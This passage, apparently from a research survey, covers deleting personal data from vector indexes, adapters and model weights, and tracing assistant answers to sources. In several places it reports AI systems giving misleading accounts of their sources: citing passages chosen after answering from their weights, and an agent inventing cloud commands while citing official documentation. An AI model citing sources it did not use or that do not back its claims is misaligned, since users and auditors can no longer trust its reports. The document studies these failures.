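Subtraction works only for simple merges. Suppose three adapters have the values 3, −1 and −1 for the same weight, and the operator wants to delete the first. If the merge is a sum, the merged value is 1, and subtracting 3 leaves −2, which is the sum of the other two. TIES, one of the merging methods described earlier, instead picks a sign for each weight and drops the values with the opposite sign. Here it picks positive, so it drops both negative values and stores 3. Subtracting 3 leaves 0, but a fresh TIES merge of the other two adapters would give −1, because their values were dropped only when the first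 adapter was present.

Kuo and colleagues use the simple kind of merge and don't keep the separate models. To delete one user's data, they retrain that user's model and subtract it from the merged model. The retraining must reproduce the original weights exactly, so it needs the same data, random seeds, software and hardware. In a test with 500 Twitter users, deleting all of them this way took 250 times less computation than retraining on the combined data after deletions. However, simple merging lowered accuracy, as it did for document adapters.

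An adapter can also suppress a document's content instead of storing it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small matrices after some of the feed-forward layers and trains only those matrices to suppress the unwanted knowledge. The knowledge is still in the base weights, so anyone who has the model files can recover it by removing the matrices, which restores the original computation.

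### Deleting text from a corpus

Deleting the handbook's text also means finding duplicate passages, older versions, cached answers, and logs of prompts that included it. The base model's weights may also contain the content. The search index needs particular care because a database can hide a record without erasing it.

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 deletion trials on five vector databases. No deleted record appeared among the first 40 search results in any trial. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examined the stored files instead. After 500 of 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts were deleted from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, searches no longer returned them, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file. The index type the paper tested in FAISS, a common search library, has no delete function.

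A model called Vec2Text can turn a vector back into approximate text. On 98 deleted biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have been lucky guesses or common names, so Chakraborttii and colleagues also looked at the 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and Vec2Text recovered details from nine. On hospital notes full of abbreviations, it recovered almost nothing. The attacker needs access to the raw files, but an old backup is enough.

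Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. This reduced recovery of the vectors to zero, even though the encrypted data stayed on disk. An ordinary database deletion isn't enough to destroy the key, because it can leave the key recoverable too.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that deleted records also influence later searches, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. The index they tested links each vector to its neighbours, and these links can stay as they were after a record is deleted. They deleted the top search result and measured how far the average of the five best vectors moved. In 53 of 54 comparisons, it moved further than when they deleted a similar record outside the top five. Even perfect deletion would produce this difference, because removing one of the top five always lets another record in, while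 removing a record from outside usually doesn't. Rebuilding the index also didn't eliminate the movement, which suggests that leftover links weren't its main cause.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested approximate unlearning on an adapter shared by many documents. They trained one rank-16 adapter on 1,000 records, then tried to remove 200 of them with three unlearning methods. For comparison, they trained another adapter on only the 800 records they wanted to keep. A method passed if its result met three conditions:

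1. **Membership.** A test based on the model's loss can't tell deleted records from records that it never trained on. The score, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and has to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. **Targeting.** The loss on the deleted records rises at least half as much as it does with retraining, and the loss on the retained records changes by at most a fifth of that amount.
3. **Usefulness.** Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rises by at most 10% on retained and on new text.

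For example, if the loss on the deleted records is 2.0 after the original training and 3.0 after retraining without them, unlearning must raise it to at least 2.5 while changing the loss on the retained records by no more than 0.2.

On abstracts of scientific papers with Llama-3.2-1B, the retrained adapter met all three conditions in all three runs. No tested setting of the three unlearning methods met all three. The method that alternates the two steps above either changed the model too little or damaged it. Four of its seven strength settings brought the average membership score close to chance, but they raised perplexity on retained records at least 12.7-fold. A model that has become bad at everything has no special memory of the deleted records, so these failures would have looked like successes if judged by the membership score alone.

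The membership score can also fail in the other direction. On a collection of books, the retrained adapters scored 0.122 with Llama and 0.257 with a Qwen model, although they had never trained on the deleted records. The comparison records came from different kinds of books, so the test was partly detecting that difference. With comparison records from the same source, the Qwen score was 0.523. Gulati and Wunder tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and allowed each method at most 100 updates, so the methods might do better with larger models or other settings.

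Even exact deletion can leak information to someone who sees the model before and after. Gulati and Wunder compared the losses of the two versions and could separate deleted from retained records almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost all the remaining data by requesting that those records be deleted. The attack works even if the system retrains perfectly each time.

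### Bringing back deleted knowledge

A relearning test trains the model a little more and measures how quickly the deleted knowledge returns. Any model would learn Keller's name if trained on the handbook again, so relearning alone doesn't show that the name survived deletion. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, counts recovery as evidence only if it is faster than in a model that never had the deleted data. The extra training material may be related to that data but can't include the test questions.

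*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares how quickly a Llama 2 model learns facts about invented authors after unlearning them and after being retrained without them. After three common unlearning methods, the model recovered the facts rapidly when trained on them again. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but not as much as retraining without the facts did.

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Operators often round the weights to 4 bits to save memory, which can erase the changes unlearning made if they are small. For example, if unlearning lowers a weight from 0.43 to 0.41 and the operator rounds to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.4, as it would have without unlearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), an audit of released models from eight unlearning methods, cites earlier findings that such rounding restores much of the forgotten content and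 that a few rounds of fine-tuning also bring it back.

Some newer methods resist rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, at 4 bits, its method's score for remembered knowledge rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on news articles but fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on books. Resistance to rounding doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, however. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), rounding alone recovered little private data, while changing how the model picks its words recovered far more.

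Handling repeated deletion requests can damage what the model is meant to keep. In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) made an image classifier forget 30 of its 100 categories, one after another, with a LoRA adapter for each. When they merged the adapters in the usual way, accuracy on the other categories fell from 60.4% to 12.7%. Their method kept it at 58.1%, but the model still correctly classified 53.8% of the images it was supposed to have forgotten. These were small image models, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

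### Finding the records to delete

Before anyone can delete or unlearn a person's material, they have to find it. If each passage has its own adapter, a list matching passages to adapters is enough. In a large training set, the link between an original document and the text used for training often disappears when software rewrites documents and packs them into long sequences of tokens.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes software that preserves the link between each training record and its authors. While the training data is being prepared, the software stores a hash of each record with the record's source and authors. When an author withdraws, the operator can look up every record that came from that author. In a test on 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor had worked on 99. Without the stored links, the operator would have to discard all 10,000, which is 101 times as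 many as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 of the records, discarding them all would remove only 1.3 times as many as necessary.

Comparing the system with discarding everything makes it look better than it is, because each record came from exactly one page and a simple list of pages and their contributors would have found the same records. Even the precise lookup deletes other people's work, because all these records had several authors. Xue also tested source code from the Linux kernel. In a set of 1,000 files with authorship recorded by line, deleting whole files to withdraw one author's work would have removed 9 times as much code as necessary. In the full set of about 44,000 files, the factor was 1.3, but Xue took the authorship of most of those files from their commit history instead of from individual lines.

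Xue then tested whether better selection improves unlearning. He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers generated from the Wikipedia pages, and applied two unlearning methods to the records of three contributors. One method had little effect. The other did less damage with the precise selection than with equally many random records, raising perplexity on the retained records from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0, compared with 7.4 to 7.5 for the random records.

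But the model may also have forgotten less. Given the beginnings of the answers it was supposed to forget, it could still complete 50% to 88% of them, compared with 76% before unlearning. For the random records, it could complete 5% to 45%. Xue suggests that the model had also learned the contributors' knowledge from other records, or that the unlearning was too weak. He ran each test only once.

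OriginBlame also tracks who wrote a record, not whom it is about. If a colleague wrote the sentence about Keller, a search for records by Keller wouldn't find it.

### Building a model so that data can be withdrawn

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model from which data owners can withdraw whole datasets. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each owner then trains a copy of its feed-forward layers, called an expert, on a private dataset while the rest of the model stays frozen. The finished model combines the experts' outputs:

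$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}\operatorname{softmax}(r_i\cdot x)\,M_i(x)$$

Here x is the vector for a token, $M_i$ is an expert, and $r_i$ is a vector used to score how well the expert suits the token. The model uses the k experts with the highest scores. The operator can withdraw a dataset by deleting its $M_i$ and $r_i$, with no further training.

Shi and colleagues built experts for seven datasets, including news, computer code and mathematics. The full model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. The evidence that the news data's influence is gone comes from the model's design, since no other expert trained on that data.

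One optional step weakens that guarantee. To improve the choice of experts, the operator can adjust all the vectors $r_i$ together on public texts chosen to resemble each private dataset. The other experts' vectors then depend slightly on the withdrawn dataset, and exact deletion would require repeating the step without that dataset. Skipping the step lowers the average only from 52.4 to 51.3.

While an expert is in the model, some of the expert's training data can leak. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether it could reproduce what followed. It did so for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them.

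FlexOlmo works for deleting whole datasets, but not single documents. To delete one news article exactly, its owner would have to retrain the news expert, which was trained on 50 billion tokens.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to delete single documents exactly from ordinary shared weights. During training, the system logs the order of the documents, the random seeds and the learning rates, and periodically saves a copy of the model. To delete a document, the operator restarts training from the last copy saved before the document was first used and repeats the rest with the document's places left blank. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, every number matched a separate reference run.

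The resulting model matches one retrained on the original batches with gaps where the deleted documents were. If the operator regroups the remaining documents to fill those gaps, training gives slightly different weights, so there is no single "model trained without the document". The method also can't help with a model trained without such a log, and it saves little training when requests are scattered. If k documents lie at random points in the training, the earliest comes on average 1/(k+1) of the way through, so the operator must repeat about half the training for one document and 99% of it for 99 documents.

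### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase "personal data concerning him or her without undue delay". One ground is that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, according to *Right of deletion* by Agencia Tributaria, the Spanish tax agency. Exceptions listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include freedom of expression, legal obligations, research and legal claims. Keller probably has a good case, since the handbook no longer needs her name.

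The article doesn't mention model weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions so that the regulation is applied consistently, addressed them in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data or obtain it by querying the model, using any means reasonably likely to be used. National authorities decide this case by case.

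According to the board, some models can't pass, including any "designed to reply with personal data from the training" when someone asks about a particular person. A document adapter is meant to reproduce what its document contains, so an adapter for the passage about Keller would probably count as personal data, and the company would have to delete it along with the text.

If an organisation used personal data unlawfully to develop a model, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If the data was used to train only a separate adapter or expert, the authority could order the erasure of that much smaller part instead of the whole model.

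The opinion leaves open whether approximate unlearning satisfies a request under Article 17. The EDPB mentions unlearning, and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", only as safeguards that organisations can offer beyond their legal duties. It sets no test for whether unlearning has worked.

Two later German documents also cover these questions. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the country's data protection authorities, examines how adding retrieval affects the issues in the EDPB's opinion, including people's rights over their data. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, January 2026) presents a consultation in which the federal data protection commissioner asked, among other things, how organisations can guarantee the rights to access, correction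 and erasure when a language model contains personal data.

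## Can an answer be traced to the document behind it?

With retrieval grounding, an operator can log every step from a document version to the passages in the prompt, and the model can cite one of those passages. With Parametric RAG, the log shows which adapters the system loaded, but the model has no sentence to cite. Neither log shows what the answer depended on. To find out, the operator has to remove or change a passage or adapter and see whether the answer changes. Removal can fail as a test when the base model's weights already contain the fact, because the model may then give the same answer without the passage or adapter.

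Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her shoes, and a shop then refuses to take them back. The company wants to know where the answer came from.

### What an operator can log

In retrieval grounding, a passage from a specific version of a document goes into the prompt, and the model gives an answer with a citation. Parametric RAG turns the document version into rewrites and questions, trains an adapter on them, and merges the adapter into the model's weights before the model answers.

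| Design | Link | What the operator can log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval grounding | Document version to passage | The version, and the passage's position and hash | Nothing, if the passage is an exact copy |
| | Passage to prompt | The full prompt | Nothing |
| | Prompt to answer | The answer | Whether the model used the passage |
| | Answer to citation | The passage that the model cites | Whether the passage backs the answer |
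| Parametric RAG | Document version to rewrites and questions | The generated text | Whether it matches the document |
| | Rewrites and questions to adapter | The training settings and a hash of the adapter file | Which facts the adapter holds |
| | Adapters to merged weights | The adapters and the weight of each | How the adapters affect one another |
| | Merged weights to answer | The answer | Which adapter the answer depends on, if any |

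Retrieved text can be traced reliably from the source document as far as the prompt. If the index stores a hash and validity dates for every passage, as Prajapati's does, the company can show which version of the return rule the assistant was given on the day of the conversation.

Errors can enter the adapter chain when a document is rewritten for training. Su and colleagues train each adapter on a rewritten passage and generated questions rather than the handbook's own wording. If the rewrite turns "unused goods" into "goods", the adapter may teach the model that worn shoes can be returned too. Someone who follows the log to the handbook will find a correct passage and no sign of the error. The operator therefore has to keep the rewrites and questions along with the adapter.

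No part of an adapter corresponds to a sentence, but the log can narrow the search to a few short passages, where a person can find the sentence about 60 days. Software can also find it by searching for text that matches the answer. However, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls citations unfaithful by design if a system adds them after writing the answer, because they come from a separate search and don't reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

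If a hypernetwork generates adapters on demand, the log must also record the hypernetwork's version. If all documents share one set of weights, the log can only list the whole collection. RING's model can also distort the text it recalls.

The chain from an answer back to its source document gets longer when several models work together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a research system called AI-Q, in which one model searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report. In one case, the note-taking model invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands that don't exist in the official documentation, and cited that documentation as its source. In another, it cited an OECD report for statistics that came from other documents. The third model copied the figures and the citation accurately, so its sentence matched the note, and the mistake was visible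 only when the note was checked against the OECD report.

### Leaving one adapter out

An operator who wants to know which adapter an answer depends on can subtract one adapter from the merged weights and see how probable the answer still is. With n adapters loaded, the score of adapter j for the answer y is

$$s_j=\log P\Big(y\mid q;\ \theta+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta\theta_i\Big)-\log P\Big(y\mid q;\ \theta+\sum_{i\neq j}\Delta\theta_i\Big)$$

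A high score means the answer becomes much less probable without the adapter. The test needs no training and only one extra calculation per adapter. If the system averages adapters instead of adding them, the operator has to keep the same divisor after removing one. Otherwise, removing one of three adapters raises the weight of the other two from 1/3 to 1/2, and the score reflects that increase as well as the removal.

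Zhu and colleagues removed adapters one at a time in this way when they built FCPRAG, but they used the results to weight the adapters, not to trace answers.

A high score doesn't show that the adapter supplied the fact. Removing an adapter takes away its practice in answering questions as well as its document. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, separated the two effects by swapping adapters instead of removing them. They trained an adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles with Llama-3.1-8B. They then asked for facts from an article by giving the model a sentence with a blank to fill in, and measured how much of the right wording it produced. Here are the results for 30 of the articles:

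| Adapter | Recall without the article | F1 with the article in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.510 |
| One from another article, chosen at random | 0.415 | 0.750 |
| The article's own | 0.507 | 0.818 |

An adapter for the wrong article brought most of the improvement when the model could read the right article, but none when it couldn't. The adapter evidently made the model better at picking answers out of a text. In a larger comparison, adapters for the wrong article achieved 82% of the right adapter's gain when the text was in the prompt and 2% when it wasn't.

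A better test would therefore replace the returns adapter with one trained on an unrelated document and compare the two answers. The result for a single answer would still be uncertain, because the right adapter raised recall by only 0.085 on these 30 articles, too little to rule out chance, and by 0.094 on all 150, where the gain was clear. Adapters with more training, like those of Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, retain more of their documents and should produce a larger difference between the two answers.

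The test also has two problems that arise with passages in a prompt. Removing an adapter that contains the 60-day rule may not change the answer if another adapter also contains the rule or if the base model had already learned it.

### Support and faithfulness

A citation has support if the cited passage backs the statement. It is faithful if the model used that passage to produce the statement. The assistant's answer, "You have 60 days", could come with any of these citations:

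| | The model used the cited passage | The model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage backs the answer** | The model reads the return rule and cites it | The model already knows the rule and cites the passage that matches |
| **The passage doesn't back the answer** | The model reads "Members have 60 days", applies it to everyone and cites it | The model already knows the rule and cites a passage about gift cards that also mentions 60 days |

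Someone who opens the cited passage can tell the rows apart but not the columns. Wallat and colleagues give an even simpler case. A model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and cites a document containing that fact, produces exactly the same output whether it read the document or not. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from its weights and then looks for a passage to cite. (Their own definition of a faithful citation requires support as well as use.)

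When the company changes the rule, correcting the passage should correct the answer if the model took "60 days" from that passage. If the model took it from its weights, it may go on giving the same answer, and the company will have followed the citation to the wrong place to fix the problem.

### How often do cited pages back the answer?

Most citations now lead to a real page, but many of those pages don't contain what the model says they do. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on open questions in biomedicine. About 35 of the 4,863 identifiers the agents cited were made up, but 15.9% of the 4,649 real citations pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim.

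In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they had 14 models write research reports from web searches. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. The share of statements whose facts matched the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced these models.

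When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of statements supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up their sources when they have to combine too many. The counting method may explain some of the failures, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including ones that the model may not have meant it to cover.

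These models ran in an agent that the researchers had set up, but audits of products that people use also find many problems. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported on how AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 31% of the responses had problems with their sources.

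In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions and got 3,474 usable overviews. About half of the 24,060 statements in them had a citation that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no citation. In one overview, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

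A classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. But it was stricter than human coders, who found support for 67 statements in a sample of 100, compared with the classifier's 54. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate the true share at 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. The questions were also longer and harder than most searches. An earlier audit of AI Overviews on non-medical topics, which Agnoli and colleagues mention, found only 11% of claims unsupported, but it used simpler questions and a different model as the checker.

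Automated checking has produced worse errors than this. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its first version's claim that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any document. A reader's question prompted a second look, which showed that faults in the checking software had produced the result.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. This makes their study the closest to the handbook case. They put questions about these facts to GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search, and had people confirm every bad citation they counted.

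Luna answered 93.5% of the plain questions correctly. Across all question types, 2.6% of its answers cited a page that contradicted them. This rate is far lower than the failure rates in the other audits, partly because the researchers counted only contradictions and not pages that didn't mention the fact. Walters and colleagues call the contradicted citations "unfaithful", but their test is about whether the cited page supports the answer, and it can't show which page the model used.

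When Luna searched, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases and relied on the short extracts in the search results. Asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered that he was, citing an out-of-date article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Someone with a log of the search would have found the article immediately, but only its date would have shown them the problem.

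Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six other model configurations the same fixed set of search results. The models gave outdated answers in 6.4% of cases when they opened no page, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could account for some of that difference, so the researchers also put the right page into the prompt. Given 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 accepted 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt.

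A reader could have caught most of the outdated answers by checking these citations. When a model gave an outdated answer and cited a page for it, the page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases. When the answer was current, the cited page contradicted it in 6 of 694 cases.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

To test whether citations are faithful, Wallat and colleagues put questions from Natural Questions to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite sources. They then took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to a different document and asked again. Such words on their own aren't evidence for anything, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore them.

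The researchers added the words to different documents and counted only the cases in which the model repeated the original statement. The model cited the altered document in 12% of these cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. As a control, they measured how often the model cites the same passage with nothing planted in it, and subtracted that rate. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

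The control makes the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited between 79% and 90% of these somewhere in its answer, which looks alarming. But without planting it cited all of them, because that was how the researchers had selected them. For the other two kinds of passage, the control rate was zero or close to it. This table shows how often planted words attracted the citation, after subtracting the control:

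| Question set | Words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage | Words planted in an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The 14.0% isn't directly comparable with Wallat and colleagues' 57%, because the models differ and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the planted words didn't reappear in the new answer.

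Other groups had made three search agents from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two of these followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third followed them slightly more often. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so rewarding correct answers did not make the citations much more faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test shows only how easily matching words attract a citation. A citation that stays in place can also be unfaithful, if the model drew the answer from its weights and then picked a passage that fits. And a passage about the Joker offers a little support for the answer once it contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could therefore be higher or lower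 than one in seven.

Agnoli and colleagues' study of Google's AI Overviews offers indirect evidence about faithfulness. They scored each overview against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between the quality of the answer and the share of its statements that the cited pages supported. Overviews without any sources scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with sources scored 39.2%. These results would be expected if Gemini, the model behind the overviews, wrote them largely from its weights, but also if the cited pages were incomplete or outdated. Agnoli and colleagues note that deciding between these explanations would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without the search.

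*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines models' internal computation for evidence that their citations are faithful. The next section discusses this kind of inspection.

### Removing passages to see what changes

Context attribution tests directly whether a passage affected the answer. The simplest method removes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the answer becomes, just like the test with adapters. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes many different combinations of passages. It then fits a score $w_i$ to each passage so that the scores predict the results:

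$$\log P(y\mid S,q)\ \approx\ b+\sum_{i\in S} w_i$$

Here S is the set of passages left in the prompt, and b is the predicted value when the prompt contains none.

For example, suppose the prompt contains the handbook's return rule, an FAQ page with the same 60-day rule, and a passage about gift cards. The assistant answers "60 days". These are invented probabilities of that answer for two models, one that has never learned the rule and one that has:

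| Passages in the prompt | Model that doesn't know the rule | Model that knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook, FAQ, gift cards | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FAQ, gift cards | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Handbook, gift cards | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Handbook, FAQ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Handbook only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FAQ only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gift cards only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The model that doesn't know the rule needs the handbook or the FAQ. But removing any single passage doesn't change its answer, so the simple method gives all three passages a score of zero.

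Using all eight combinations solves this. The logarithm of 0.9 is −0.11 and that of 0.1 is −2.30. The four combinations with the handbook average −0.11. Two of the four without it include the FAQ, so their average is halfway between −0.11 and −2.30, or −1.20. The handbook's score is the difference between the two averages, which is 1.10 when calculated from unrounded figures. The FAQ also gets 1.10, and the gift cards get zero. (ContextCite also favours solutions in which most scores are zero, but this calculation leaves that out.) With 20 passages there would be more than a million combinations, so in practice the method uses only a sample.

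A high score is evidence that the passage influenced the answer, but not that it supports the answer. If the model misread "Members have 60 days" as a rule for everyone, that passage would get a high score.

### When the model already knows the fact

For the model with the rule in its weights, every combination in the table gives 0.9, so every score is zero. The handbook passage contains the answer, yet it gets the same score as the passage about gift cards.

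In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a LoRA adapter on cybersecurity documents for each of three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Then they assembled 1,987 questions, each with three text segments from the training documents and three from documents the models had never seen. They ran ContextCite and three other attribution methods on each model before and after the training, with the same segments in the prompt.

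The rankings of the segments changed a lot after training. Agreement between the original and the trained model's rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. The measure gives most weight to the top places, and two random rankings of six segments would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance. Some of the change may be unrelated to the training, because small differences can reorder segments that are about equally useful.

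Methods that measure the answer's probability, including ContextCite, also tended to give lower scores after training. A company that discards low-scoring passages could therefore lose the one that confirms the answer, just because the model has learned that answer.

Trinh and colleagues then tested whether the scores could separate the two sources of knowledge. They used only questions that the trained model, but not the original model, could answer without any text. For each segment, they used the score to guess whether its content was also in the weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

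That result is weaker evidence against the four methods than it seems. None of them was designed for this task, and the researchers had to invent the rule that turns a score into a guess. A segment's correct label also depends only on whether it came from the training documents, but the model may not have learned everything in them and may already have learned some of the other material.

There is also disagreement about what a score should measure. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that helps answer the question to score highly even if its content is already in the model's weights. But if the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a score of zero accurately reflects that removing it makes no difference. These aims conflict when the passage and the weights are each enough to produce the answer, because removing one leaves the other in place.

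Changing the passage instead of removing it, as in the earlier "Milan" test with ATLAS, avoids this problem. One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation is that the model should change its statement or rely on something else when someone alters the relevant information. But the changed passage disagrees with the weights, and the model may handle that conflict differently from the original case, in which both contained the same rule.

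### Tracing an answer to the original training data

If the handbook had no effect on the answer, the base model must have learned the 60-day rule from its original training data. Most companies don't have that data, and a developer who does would have to search trillions of tokens. Researchers have tried to trace answers by estimating each document's influence, by looking for matching text in the training data, and by training models to name their sources.

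The influence of a training document is the change in the answer if the developer had trained the model without it. Retraining a large model for every document is out of the question, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect a probability. For a training document z, the estimate is

$$I(z)=\nabla_\theta \log P(y\mid q;\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log P(z;\theta)$$

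where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The estimate is high if the change in the weights that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, calculated such estimates for models with up to 52 billion parameters. H is far too large to compute for such models, so they had to approximate it.

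An influence estimate indicates how much a document contributed to causing an answer, so it addresses faithfulness, not support. A document can have a strong influence because it resembles the answer in style or topic, even if it doesn't contain the fact. With document adapters, an operator can remove a passage's contribution exactly instead of estimating it, but the objections above still apply to the result.

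*OLMoTrace* (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes an answer from an OLMo model and, within seconds, finds long word-for-word matches in the model's training data, which is public. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document or that the document is right. For example, "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days" probably occurs on thousands of shopping sites, so a match with one of them doesn't show where the model learned it. The method also misses documents that express the same fact in other words.

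In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained a model to name its sources. They attached an identifier to each training document so that the model would learn the two together, then taught the model to give the identifier with its answer. A reader can open the document with that identifier and check whether it supports the answer. But the model produces the identifier from its weights, as it does the answer, so it can name the wrong document. Even when the named document contains the fact, the model may have learned it from another one.

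## Can the model's knowledge and its sources be inspected?

People can read a text corpus and search it for errors, which they can't do with a document adapter. Models trained to describe what a set of weights contains often get the topic right but miss the details. With either design, the company also needs to know whether the model accepts what a document says and whether a given answer came from that document. Researchers test acceptance by giving the model related tasks and arguing with it. They trace an answer to its source by examining the model's internal computation, which works well when only the text or only the weights could have supplied the answer. Much less is known about cases where both could have.

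An auditor checking how the assistant handles the 60-day return rule needs a different test for each of three possible problems. The corpus may contain the rule while the model still answers "30 days". The model may state the rule correctly but drop it as soon as a customer objects. Or it may keep answering "60 days" even when customers object, but because it learned that figure from another shop's website.

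### Reading the contents of a store

To check a corpus for the old rule, the auditor searches for "30 days" and reads the passages that come up. This shows what the company has stored, but not what the model will output.

An adapter for one passage is a list of 2.36 million numbers, none of which stands for "60". Tang and colleagues tested whether such lists reflect which documents they came from. They compared the adapters for their 807 passages of 2025 news in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Passages from the same article share people and events, so their adapters should be more alike than adapters from different articles.

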